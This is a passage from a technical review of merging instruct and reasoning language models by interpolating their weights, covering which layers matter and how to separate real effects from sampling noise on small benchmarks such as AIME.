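| 12–35 | 69.5 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 13,159 | 100.0 |
| 0–35 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 17,574 | 100.0 |

The paper places most of the reasoning pattern in the middle and later layers. It also states that blending a single third of the layers produces no thinking behaviour, but its own results contradict this. The closing tag appears in 11% of answers when only the middle third is blended and in 31% when only the last third is, compared with 1.4% for a uniform blend at λ = 0.4.

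The accuracy gained from blending a third depends on which other thirds are already blended.

| Third added | To the Instruct model | To one other blended third | To both other blended thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | −4.1 | +4.4 (with 12–23) | +11.0 |
| 12–23 | +8.1 | +16.6 (with 0–11), +18.1 (with 24–35) | not tested |
| 24–35 | +4.8 | +14.8 (with 12–23) | +21.4 |

Interpolating only the first third of the layers lowers accuracy, but adding it to the other two thirds raises accuracy by 11.0 points, almost a third of the full blend's gain over the Instruct model. This makes it hard to argue that the early layers contribute little. The group didn't test blending only the first and last thirds, which would have shown how much accuracy the full blend loses without its middle layers.

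The closing tag follows a simpler pattern. The Instruct model never produced it in 1,920 answers, which puts its log-odds at roughly −7.6 or lower. Blending the middle third raises them to −2.1 and blending the last third raises them to −0.8, increases of at least 5.4 and 6.8. If these increases add up, blending both thirds should give log-odds of at least 4.6, or a thinking ratio of 99%. The measured ratio is 100%, so the jump from 11% and 31% doesn't require an interaction between the two thirds. Adding the first third to the middle third raises the log-odds by 2.1. If adding it to the last third had the same effect, that untested combination would have a thinking ratio of about 78%.

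### Comparing a range with a uniform blend

Blending more layers brings in more of the reasoning model, wherever those layers are. A result can therefore be attributed to the layers' location only after comparing the partial blend with a uniform blend that contains the same amount of the reasoning model. The simplest measure of that amount is the average λ over all layers. Blending 24 of 36 layers at λ = 0.8 gives an average of 0.8 × 24/36 = 0.53, and blending 12 gives 0.27.

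Distance in weight space is another measure. If Δ_ℓ is the distance between the two parents' weights in layer ℓ, a blend has moved this fraction of the way from the non-reasoning model to the reasoning model:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_\ell \lambda_\ell^2\,\Delta_\ell^2}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^2}}$$

Blending all layers with the same λ gives d = λ. If all layers differ equally between the two models, blending only a range of them gives a d larger than the average λ, because squaring gives more weight to concentrated changes. In that case, blending two-thirds of the layers at λ = 0.8 gives d = 0.8 × √(2/3) = 0.65, and blending one-third gives d = 0.46.

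The next table compares each partial blend with the uniform blends that match it on these two measures. The uniform values are approximate because they come from straight lines between neighbouring points on the whole-model AIME'25 curve. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with tokens in brackets.

| Blended layers | Measured | Uniform blend, same average λ | Uniform blend, same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
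| 0–11 | 42.5 (32,151) | 53.4 (15,300) | 59.9 (11,700) |
| 12–23 | 54.7 (20,679) | 53.4 (15,300) | 59.9 (11,700) |
| 24–35 | 51.4 (14,987) | 53.4 (15,300) | 59.9 (11,700) |
| 0–23 | 59.1 (18,044) | 65.3 (11,700) | 73.5 (14,000) |
| 12–35 | 69.5 (13,159) | 65.3 (11,700) | 73.5 (14,000) |

Interpolating only layers 12–35 scores about four points above the uniform blend with the same average λ, but four points below the one at the same distance. Its results nearly match those of the uniform blend at λ = 0.6, which scores 71.0% with 12,681 tokens. That uniform blend is slightly more accurate and uses slightly fewer tokens, so it dominates the partial one. Each of the other partial blends in the table also has a uniform blend that dominates it. An operator therefore has no reason to prefer any of these ranges, although a different λ inside the range might do better.

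Comparing two ranges of the same width gives better evidence about the effect of location. Layers 0–23 and 12–35 have the same average λ, but the later range is 10.4 points more accurate and uses 4,885 fewer tokens. The earlier range also falls well below both matched uniform blends. If the gap between the two ranges is larger than chance would produce, the position of the blended layers matters.

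Interpolating equal numbers of layers can still change the weights by different amounts. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the Qwen3-4B parents layer by layer and found that it peaks in the middle-to-deep layers. If, for illustration, the first, middle and last thirds of the layers held 25%, 30% and 45% of the total squared distance, then at λ = 0.8 interpolating layers 12–35 would give d = 0.69, and layers 0–23 only 0.59. On the whole-model curve, that difference corresponds to about five points, or half of the observed gap.

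### Damage at the edges of a range

During training, each layer adapts to the output of the layers before it. A uniform blend uses the same mixture in every layer, but a partial blend changes abruptly at the edge of the blended range. The unblended layers after that edge receive input from layers they never trained with. A low score can therefore mean that the blended layers contribute nothing to reasoning, or that they contribute something but also disrupt the rest of the network.

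Blending only layers 0–11 seems to disrupt the model. The blend is less accurate than the Instruct model, and its answers are more than twice as long, yet none of them contain the closing tag. If the blend had merely failed to improve the Instruct model's reasoning, the answers wouldn't have doubled in length. Counting repetition loops would show how much of the extra text is broken output.

The effect of an early change also has more layers in which to grow. Written out layer by layer, Yang and colleagues' bound on how much the final layer's output can change between two coefficients λ and λ′ is

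$$|\lambda-\lambda'|\sum_\ell a_\ell\,\Delta_\ell\prod_{j>\ell} b_j$$

Here a_ℓ measures how strongly layer ℓ's output responds to a change in its own weights, and b_j is the largest factor by which layer j can enlarge a difference in its input. They use the formula to explain why middle-to-deep layers have stronger effects, since Δ_ℓ is larger there. But the product of the b_j is larger for early layers whenever these factors exceed 1. If every b_j were 1.1, a difference arising in layer 11 would pass through 24 more layers and grow almost tenfold, while one arising in layer 30 would grow by only 61%. The formula gives an upper limit, so it can't show which effect is larger in a real network.

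Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* that damage depends on which layers are replaced. They copied eight consecutive layers at a time from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, into UltraMedical, a medical model with the same architecture. Each copy, called a graft, is a layer-range test with λ = 1 inside the range. Grafting early layers lowered accuracy on both mathematics and medical questions. Grafting the final eight layers sharply reduced medical accuracy and often made the model repeat itself. Grafts in between did little damage to the medical score. A good result from interpolating middle layers may therefore partly reflect that replacing those layers does less damage.

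### Feed-forward and attention parts

Taiqiang Wu and colleagues also interpolated the feed-forward and attention parts separately, again at λ = 0.8 on AIME'25. Keeping the Instruct model's feed-forward parts in every layer reduced the thinking ratio from 99.95% to 0.68%. Keeping its attention parts instead hardly changed the ratio (99.90%) but reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%. They inferred that the feed-forward parts produce step-by-step thinking and the attention parts provide the knowledge needed to think correctly.

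The two parts are very different in size. In each layer of Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward part has about 75 million weights and the attention part about 26 million. Averaged over all the weights in the layers, blending only the feed-forward parts at λ = 0.8 gives a λ of 0.59, and blending only the attention parts gives 0.21. The uniform blends closest to those values produce nearly the same results:

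| | Average λ | Thinking ratio (%) | Mean@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward parts only | 0.59 | 99.9 | 71.5 |
| Uniform blend | 0.60 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Attention parts only | 0.21 | 0.7 | – |
| Uniform blend | 0.20 | 0.0 | 52.2 |

The number of blended weights is therefore enough to explain the module results, without either part having a special role. The test does show that, at λ = 0.8, blending the feed-forward parts is enough to get the closing tag, blending the attention parts is not, and reaching 80.5% requires blending both. It doesn't show that attention supplies knowledge, because accuracy could drop for many reasons.

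A fairer test would blend just one of the three tables in each layer's feed-forward part and compare the result with the attention-only blend. Each table has about 25 million weights, nearly the same number as the whole attention part. If the feed-forward weights cause long reasoning, the closing tag should appear more often with the feed-forward table than with the attention-only blend.

### Where different measures place reasoning

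Researchers have also tried to locate reasoning without testing each range, by calculating a score for every layer. Their results disagree.

| | What it measures | Models | Where it is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiqiang Wu and colleagues | Accuracy and closing tags after blending a range | Qwen3-4B pair | Middle and last thirds |
| Yang and colleagues | Distance between the parents' weights | Qwen3-4B pair | Middle-to-deep layers |
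| *QA-Merging* | Difference in the parents' internal activity | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its R1-distilled counterpart | Middle-to-late layers |
| *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* | Curvature of the loss times squared weight change | The corresponding 7B pair | First and last layers |

*QA-Merging* feeds the same questions to both parents and measures the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between their internal activity after each layer. The distance averages 0.046 for the eight layers where it is largest and 0.035 for the other 20. Those eight layers make up 29% of the network and account for 34% of the total distance, so the concentration is mild. Each layer adds its output to a running total from the layers before it, so a difference that arises early can persist and count toward the distance of later layers that did not cause it.

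The paper does show that treating these eight layers separately helps. Without the layer selection, average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 62.7% to 58.7%. Most of the drop came from AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 26.7% to 16.7%, the equivalent of three problems. Accuracy also rose quickly as the method calibrated more layers, in order of their score, and levelled off at about eight. But the paper doesn't compare these with eight randomly chosen layers, so the plateau could mean that any eight would work as well.

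The index in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging* builds on the approximation for the change in loss given earlier. For each layer it multiplies the total curvature, summed over all directions, by the squared weight change δ_ℓ between the parents:

$$S_\ell = \operatorname{tr}(H_\ell)\,\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert_2^2$$

A layer scores highly if its weights changed a lot, if small changes to them have a large effect on the loss, or both. Suppose the weights in layer A moved by 1 unit and its total curvature is 100, while those in layer B moved by 5 units and its curvature is 1. Layer B ranks first by weight distance, but layer A has the higher index, at 100 compared with 25. The peaks at the ends of the network can therefore occur even if the weights changed most in the middle.

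The index assumes that the direction of the weight change isn't closely aligned with the directions of highest curvature, and that the loss is nearly flat at the non-reasoning model, so that only curvature matters. The second assumption is plausible for text like the model's training data, but the paper estimates curvature from 32 sequences of random tokens, and nothing in the model's training would make the loss flat on those. Using random tokens avoids tying the index to one benchmark, but it also means the index contains no information about reasoning in particular.

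Layers with a high index receive a larger share of the reasoning model. In support of this rule, lowering the coefficient by 0.2 cost more accuracy in high-index layers than in low-index ones. The rule also changes the average coefficient, though. If the indices are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and their mean is S̄, the average λ differs from its target by

$$0.15\,(\bar S-1)$$

If the values peak sharply at the two ends and are low in between, S̄ might be 0.3, which would lower an intended average of 0.50 to about 0.40. Adding this step shortened the answers of one 1.5-billion-parameter merge by 392 tokens, and some of that reduction could come from using less of the reasoning model overall.

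None of these measures directly shows where reasoning happens. Weight distance shows where training changed the weights most, activity distance shows where the two models' calculations differ, and the curvature index estimates where a change affects the loss most. A layer can be sensitive because it is important for all text, without being responsible for long reasoning. The first and last layers may be the easiest to damage, while the layers between them may contain more of the useful change. This could reconcile the peaks at the ends with the blending results.

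### Moving a graft through the network

Lee and colleagues tested layer location much more thoroughly, using six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. Each set contained a pretrained, an Instruct and a reasoning model. They recorded internal activity at 11 points in every layer and measured how similar the activity was between every pair of points. They then used a method from brain imaging to reduce these similarities to one coordinate per layer, and looked for a run of neighbouring layers whose coordinates differed most between the pretrained and reasoning models.

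The selected spans covered 15% to 35% of the layers. Copying them into the Instruct models raised average accuracy by 3.2 points on 87 MATH-500 problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. The group then moved grafts of the same width through the network two layers at a time. On average, accuracy was higher the more a graft overlapped the selected span, and grafts with no overlap made the Instruct models worse. The selected graft beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, though 10 of the 18 confidence intervals include zero.

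The size of the weight change doesn't seem to explain this. The median rank correlation between weight change and the shift in the coordinate was −0.014, close to zero. A graft of equal width centred on the layers whose weights had changed most scored lower than the selected graft in all 18 combinations. This improves on comparing thirds because it separates position from weight change across several model families.

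A gain in average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. Across all models and benchmarks, models with grafts at the selected layers still solved 91.9% of the problems that the Instruct models had solved, and they solved 18.1% of those the Instruct models had not. With grafts at other layers, they solved 82.2% and 10.0%, respectively.

The selected grafts also lengthened answers, so the group checked whether length alone could produce the gains by appending "Wait" whenever an unmodified Instruct model stopped too early. On the 87 MATH-500 problems, the selected graft beat this forced continuation in three of the five models, but the shorter of two forced lengths beat the graft in the other two. On AIME, the graft did better in four of the five, and the fifth model scored almost zero either way. Longer answers may therefore explain part of the benefit on easier problems.

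The result doesn't locate reasoning in one fixed set of layers. The span covered layers 15 to 22 of 32 in the Llama model, while a separate analysis of Olmo 3 7B followed layers 8 to 14 of 32. The spans also depended on the questions used to select them. None of the spans selected with AIME 2025 problems overlapped those selected with MATH-500 problems, and only one of the six beat the average of three random spans on AIME 2025 itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method works best on problems the models can solve.

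These comparisons are between grafts, so they help an experimenter choose where to put one. They don't show whether a graft gives a better trade-off between accuracy and reasoning length than a uniform blend with the same average λ.

### Controls for a claim about layers

A sound test compares each range with a uniform blend that has the same average λ, and compares the ranges with each other at equal weight change. To match two ranges on weight change, the experimenter adds up the squared distances Δ_ℓ² in each and adjusts λ so that both blends move the weights equally far. In the example above, layers 0–23 and 12–35 hold 55% and 75% of the squared distance, so λ = 0.80 in the later range corresponds to 0.93 in the earlier one. Matching on weight change generally undoes the match on average λ, so the experimenter should report results under both, because a conclusion that holds under only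 one is weak.

Testing randomly chosen layers shows how well a range of layers could do by luck. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used this control when it transferred attention patterns, rather than weights, between models to find which layers carry a learned bias. Swapping a middle band of layers transferred 61% to 73% of the difference in behaviour. Twenty random six-layer sets in each of two model families, drawn from outside the relevant layers, all transferred less than 30%. An earlier run went wrong because a programming error made six of the eight random sets overlap the layers under test, so the list of selected layers is worth checking before looking at the scores.

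For weight blending, the random sets should be contiguous ranges of layers. Twelve scattered layers could have up to 24 edges, while layers 12–23 have two, so scattered sets would suffer more damage from mismatched neighbours. Lowering λ to zero gradually over several layers, instead of all at once, also tests for edge damage. A large change in the result would suggest that the sharp edge was responsible, rather than the content of the range.

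The reverse swap starts from the reasoning model and replaces a range of its layers with the non-reasoning model's. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped blocks in both directions between pretrained and fine-tuned models. Copying layers into the non-reasoning model tests whether they are sufficient for an improvement, while replacing them in the reasoning model tests whether they are necessary. Layers can be sufficient without being necessary. In Lee and colleagues' medical experiment, copying layers 13–18 from UltraMedical into its Instruct parent raised accuracy by 6.4 points, but copying the parent's versions of those layers into UltraMedical didn't lower its accuracy.

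With λ = 1 inside the range, replacing layers 0–11 of the reasoning model with those of the non-reasoning model gives exactly the same model as replacing layers 12–35 of the non-reasoning model with those of the reasoning model. Eight models, including the two parents, therefore cover every way of choosing each third of the layers from either parent, in both directions.

Freezing layers during training also tests whether they are necessary, and it avoids mismatched layers because the other layers can adapt to the frozen ones. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) froze the weights in one third of a vision-language model during reinforcement learning. Freezing the middle or last third removed most of the gain from training, while freezing the first third had a much weaker effect. This supports the view that middle and late layers matter, at least in models that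 reason about images. The method requires a new training run for each range of layers, so it can't be applied to two finished checkpoints.

Finally, each range needs testing at several values of λ, because the closing tag appears suddenly as λ increases. At λ = 0.8, blending the last third of Qwen3-4B gives a thinking ratio of 31%. If its log-odds rise linearly with λ from the Instruct model's value, the ratio would reach at least 70% at λ = 1. Blending the same 12 layers would probably have produced almost no tags at λ = 0.6, but might have produced them in most answers at λ = 1.

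## Telling a real effect from sampling noise

Two blends rarely get identical scores, even when neither is better. An evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce before attributing a difference to λ or to particular layers.

### The variance of Mean@k

Let p_q be the chance that a model answers question q correctly. One answer scores 1 with probability p_q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_q(1 − p_q), and averaging k answers divides that by k. The value of p_q also differs between questions, and a benchmark holds only n of the many questions it could have held. Together these give

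$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{Mean@}k)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_q)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_q(1-p_q)]}{nk}$$

where E is the average over all possible questions. The first term is question error and the second is sampling error. Extra answers per question shrink only the second. The square root of a variance is the standard error, and a score usually lands within two standard errors of the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same split to plan evaluations.

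With one answer per question, the two terms add up to A(1 − A)/n, where A is the model's accuracy. For the 30 problems of one year's AIME, that gives a standard error of 8 to 9 points at any accuracy between 30% and 70%.

Neither term can be negative, so the sampling variance can't exceed

$$\frac{A(1-A)}{nk}$$

This upper bound is useful because papers publish A but seldom p_q for each question. With 64 answers to each of the 30 questions, the sampling error is at most 1.1 points at 50% accuracy and 0.9 points at 80%.

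We can measure each part by repeating runs on the same questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran reasoning models on AIME 2024 with ten random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Because the questions stay the same, the spread of the ten scores measures sampling error at k = 1. Subtracting the square of this error from A(1 − A)/n leaves the square of the question error.

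| Points | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 28.7 | 52.3 |
| Sampling error, one answer per question | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Sampling error, 64 answers per question | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Question error | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Total, one answer per question | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Total, 64 answers per question | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Sampling 64 answers instead of one nearly eliminates the sampling error but reduces the total error by only a fifth to a quarter. These estimates are rough, because a spread calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. They also suggest real sampling errors are around 60% to 70% of the upper bound.

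Hochlehnert and colleagues describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Accuracy on 30 independently answered questions can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the largest AIME value in their results is 8.9. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

The published AIME'25 scores for the Qwen3-4B Thinking model put its question error between 4.9 and 7.2 points. The model never solved 3 of the 30 problems in 64 attempts, so it must have averaged 89% on the other 27 to reach 80.4% overall. That difference alone gives a question error of at least 4.9 points. The upper limit is the square root of A(1 − A)/n, where A is the overall accuracy and n is the number of problems.

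### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most of the question error disappears when both models answer the same questions, because a hard set lowers both scores. The evaluator calculates the difference d_q between the two models' accuracies on each question, then uses the spread of those differences:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{\operatorname{sd}(d_q)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose one blend scores 100%, 80%, 40% and 0% on four questions and another scores 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. Their averages differ by 5 points. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of that difference is 31 points because the questions vary so much in difficulty. Pairing the scores by question gives differences of 0, 10, 10 and 0 points, and their mean has a standard error of 2.9 points.

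Pairing does not reduce sampling error, because the two models' answers vary independently. Sida Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that sampling error usually exceeds question error in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, with one answer per question, the paired question error was typically less than half the sampling error. It was about a sixth of the sampling error for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Neighbouring blends are also closely related, so their ratio may be closer to that of the two training runs.

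Wang also offers a rule of thumb for results with one answer per question. On many benchmarks, the paired difference between two models has a variance of about A(1 − A)/n, the same as the variance of one model's score. A reader can therefore judge a published difference without seeing the answers to individual questions.

### Answers and questions that come in groups

Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. The 1,920 answers in a 64-sample AIME run come from 30 questions, with 64 answers each, and answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, pooling gives a standard error of 1.1 points, but the total standard error is 6.6 points.

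Questions can also come in groups, such as several about one passage. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them. With real model scores, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, but 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

Results on competition problems may also cluster by year. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tested models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025 and found that accuracy differed widely between years. Most models did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 problems. Combining three years of AIME gives 90 questions but only three groups, which is too few to estimate how much accuracy varies between years.

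### The bootstrap, and skewed token counts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation. A program draws n questions at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result from all the stored answers that both models gave to those questions, which preserves the pairing. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. If the claim is only about these particular questions, the program keeps every question and resamples the stored answers within each.

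Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, where the formulas above suffice. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as a percentage saving in tokens, a blend's height above the random-routing line, Pass@k or Vote@k.

Looping answers make the uncertainty in a token count harder to estimate. In a hypothetical case, a blend uses 12,000 tokens on each of 29 AIME problems and loops to 80,000 on every attempt at the thirtieth. Its mean is about 14,300 tokens, with a standard error of 2,200 that comes entirely from the looping problem. About 36% of bootstrap rounds would omit that problem and give a mean of exactly 12,000. If the comparison blend loops on the same problem, using paired differences removes most of this uncertainty.

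Accuracy averaged over several benchmarks can vary less between runs than accuracy on one benchmark. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested the same Qwen3-1.7B weights three times with different seeds, using the same questions from AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and the HMMT competition, with eight answers per question. Across the four benchmarks, mean length stayed between 18,563 and 18,624 tokens and mean accuracy between 34.0% and 35.3%. On HMMT alone, accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%.

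Both the bootstrap and the usual formulas give intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For one answer per question, they recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian equivalent. They provide a small software library, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, another tool for small samples.

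### Which published differences stand out

Without results for each question, a reader can't run a paired test on the published sweeps. The upper bound on sampling error still gives a cautious test of whether two models differ on these particular 30 problems:

$$\mathrm{SE}\le\sqrt{\frac{A_1(1-A_1)+A_2(1-A_2)}{nk}}$$

Here are several AIME'25 differences from Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, who drew 64 answers per question.

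| Comparison | Accuracy (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error, at most | Difference ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B: layers 12–35 at λ = 0.8, and all layers at 0.6 | 69.5 and 71.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4B: layers 12–23 and layers 24–35 | 54.7 and 51.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 4B: layers 12–35 and layers 0–23 | 69.5 and 59.1 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 4B: λ = 0.8 and the Thinking model | 80.5 and 80.4 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
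| 30B-A3B: λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.55 | 73.6 and 69.4 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 30B-A3B: λ = 0.9 and the Thinking model | 86.0 and 85.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A ratio of about 2 is the conventional threshold for a single comparison chosen in advance. Blending only layers 12–35 is therefore indistinguishable from a uniform blend at λ = 0.6, and the uniform blend's small lead can't show that it dominates the partial one. The middle third's lead over the last third is borderline. Its ratio rises to about 3 if the true sampling error is two-thirds of the bound, but comparing all three thirds with each other also raises the threshold to about 2.4.

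The gap between the two wide ranges is much too large to be sampling error, so the later layers give a better blend for these problems at λ = 0.8. We can be less sure that the same gap would appear on new problems. If it varied between problems with a standard deviation of 25 points, its standard error for new problems would be 4.6 points, and the ratio of the gap to its standard error would fall from 6.8 to about 2.3.

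At λ = 0.8, the 4-billion-parameter blend got 1,545 of its 1,920 answers right and the Thinking model got 1,544, so there is no detectable difference in accuracy. But the blend used an average of 5,239 fewer tokens per answer on these problems, and that difference is too large to attribute to sampling noise. As with accuracy, the variance has an upper bound. For the length of one answer, it can't exceed T(C − T), where T is the mean length and C is the length cap. With a cap of 81,920 tokens, the difference would have a standard error of at most 1,140, which puts it at least 4.6 standard errors from zero.

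The dip at λ = 0.55 in the larger pair is harder to dismiss as sampling noise. It is the most suspicious of ten steps between neighbouring models, and it just passes the threshold adjusted for ten comparisons, about 2.8 standard errors. But a standard error doesn't cover every way two runs can differ. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical configurations on five clusters and saw AIME 2024 scores vary by up to 8 points for one small model and 6 for the 7-billion-parameter model, even after averaging over seeds. Running both blends again on the same machine would show whether the dip comes from the weights.

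Yang and colleagues drew far fewer answers, so their AIME results are weaker evidence of overthinking. Their λ = 0.7 blend beat the Thinking model by 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 3.3 on AIME 2025. If the scores come from four answers per question, as the published decimals suggest, the standard errors of these leads could be as high as 5.1 and 5.7 points. Even with eight answers per question, neither lead would clearly exceed chance if the standard errors were at their maximum.

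### Noise that looks like a layer effect

*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* shows how easily noise can be mistaken for an effect of particular layers. For 1.5-billion-parameter models, the two best versions of its layer-by-layer method each score 26.7% on AIME 2024 (8 of 30 correct), while the strongest earlier method scores 23.3% (7 of 30).

With one answer to each of 30 problems, the 95% Wilson interval is 14% to 44% for 8 correct answers and 12% to 41% for 7. A sign test, which uses only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, is more sensitive than comparing these intervals. But even if the same model is right on all of those problems, there must be at least six of them for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so no difference below 20 percentage points can be significant.

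The protocol used greedy decoding, with one answer per question. According to its checklist, the paper reports no error bars because decoding is deterministic and variance across runs is therefore minimal. Greedy decoding removes sampling error but leaves question error, which it can make larger. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding makes the answer certain to be right when that chance is above one half and certain to be wrong when it is below, which triples the variance between questions. On 30 questions, the question error would rise from 5.3 to 9.1 percentage points.

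Averaging over benchmarks carries this noise into the headline score. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 0.56 points in an average of six equally weighted benchmarks. The paper credits its final step, which converts the curvature index into coefficients, with an accuracy gain of 0.6 points in one version. Solving one more AIME problem would have produced almost the same gain. The paper also infers that moderate variation between layers works best, although accuracy changed by only about 0.3 points over the middle of the range it tested.

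The table also gives the wrong average for ACM-TIES, one of the earlier methods. Its six scores average 44.8%, but the table gives 43.6%, which puts it below AIM, another method that it actually beats. The main claim, a gain of 4.2 points over ACM-TIES, matches neither average. The best new merge averages 48.8%, so the gain is 4.0 points with the correct average and 5.2 with the printed one.

The larger benchmarks give the method more support. The layer-by-layer version of task arithmetic scores 4.5 points higher on GSM8K and 5.7 points higher on MATH-500 than the standard version, which uses the same coefficient in every layer. By Wang's rule of thumb, these gains are about 4 and 2.8 standard errors, so they probably reflect a real improvement. But the improvement may not come from varying the coefficient between layers, because the new method tuned its average coefficient on 64 GSM8K questions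 while the earlier methods kept their published settings.

### Picking the best of many blends

Even among equally good blends, the expected lead of the winner over the true accuracy grows with the number tested.

| Equal blends tested | Expected lead of the best (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 2.0 |

With 64 answers per AIME question and a standard error of 1 point, the highest score among ten equally accurate blends would be 1.5 points too high on average. With one answer per question, the 7-billion-parameter model's sampling error of 6.3 points would raise this overestimate to almost 10 points. Any error from the choice of questions that all the blends share doesn't add to it, because an easy set of questions raises every score.

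The best result for the larger Qwen3 pair is only slightly higher than we would expect from sampling noise alone. The blends at λ = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 and the Thinking model average 85.0%, and the highest of the four is 86.0%, 1.0 point above that average. If all four were equally accurate, we would expect the highest to be up to about 0.8 points above the average by chance.

Searching over layers creates many more chances for a blend to score well by luck. A model with 36 layers has 25 blocks of 12 consecutive layers and 666 blocks of any length. Comparing the best block with the worst inflates the apparent effect further, since the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores of ten equally accurate blends is about 3.1 standard errors of a single score.

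Several precautions help:

- **Held-out questions.** An evaluator could choose λ on AIME 2024 and report accuracy on AIME 2025. New answers to the original questions remove inflation from sampling error, but the chosen blend may still happen to suit those questions.
- **Hypotheses fixed in advance.** Someone who predicts that layers 12–23 will beat layers 24–35, before generating any answers, needs only the ordinary threshold.
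- **A correction for multiple tests.** The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. The required ratio rises from 1.96 for one comparison to 2.8 for ten and 3.1 for 25.
- **Repeat runs.** Fresh answers from the winner and its closest rivals cost much less than repeating the sweep. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that even two sets of five runs can differ.

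Hochlehnert and colleagues applied a common protocol to published reasoning models and found that many reported gains disappeared. OpenRS, a family of 1.5-billion-parameter models, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks, but showed no significant improvement over the starting model when retested. For most models trained from that starting model, the gains were no larger than the variation in its own scores between seeds.

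### The 90% intervals of Lan and colleagues

Lan and colleagues drew 90% confidence intervals around their curves for AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, which is unusual in this field. Their bands are about 16% narrower than the more common 95% intervals would be, because they extend 1.64 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

Two blends can differ significantly even when their error bands overlap. When two 90% intervals of equal width just touch, the scores differ by 3.3 times the standard error of either score. If the runs are independent, this is 2.3 standard errors of the difference, which is significant at the usual 5% level. Bands computed only from repeated runs also leave out the error from sampling the questions.

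With 20 repeats per blend, the fine sweep from λ = 0.60 to 0.70 has a sampling error of at most about 2.0 points per blend, or 2.9 for the difference between two blends. A rise of 2 or 3 points over one 0.01 step could therefore be noise, but a sustained rise over several steps is more convincing. The exact λ at which a jump begins is less certain than the existence of the jump.

### How many questions and answers to plan for

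Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ between two models:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{k}\right)$$

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true paired difference, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the two models' average sampling variances for a single answer. The factor containing the two z values is 7.85 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

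In Miller's main example, the two models' accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions and have a correlation of 0.5. He gives the paired variance, ω², as 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. But his formula for ω² gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727.

The following table uses Wang's results instead. It assumes accuracy near 50%, a total paired variance of 0.25 for one answer per question, and a question error half as large as the sampling error, so ω² = 0.05 and σ₁² + σ₂² = 0.20. The last column applies only to claims about AIME's 30 problems and uses the upper bound on sampling error.

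| Difference to detect | Questions, 1 answer each | Questions, 8 answers each | Questions, 64 answers each | Answers per question for AIME's 30 problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,900 | 1,470 | 1,040 | 330 |
| 5 points | 785 | 236 | 167 | 53 |
| 10 points | 197 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

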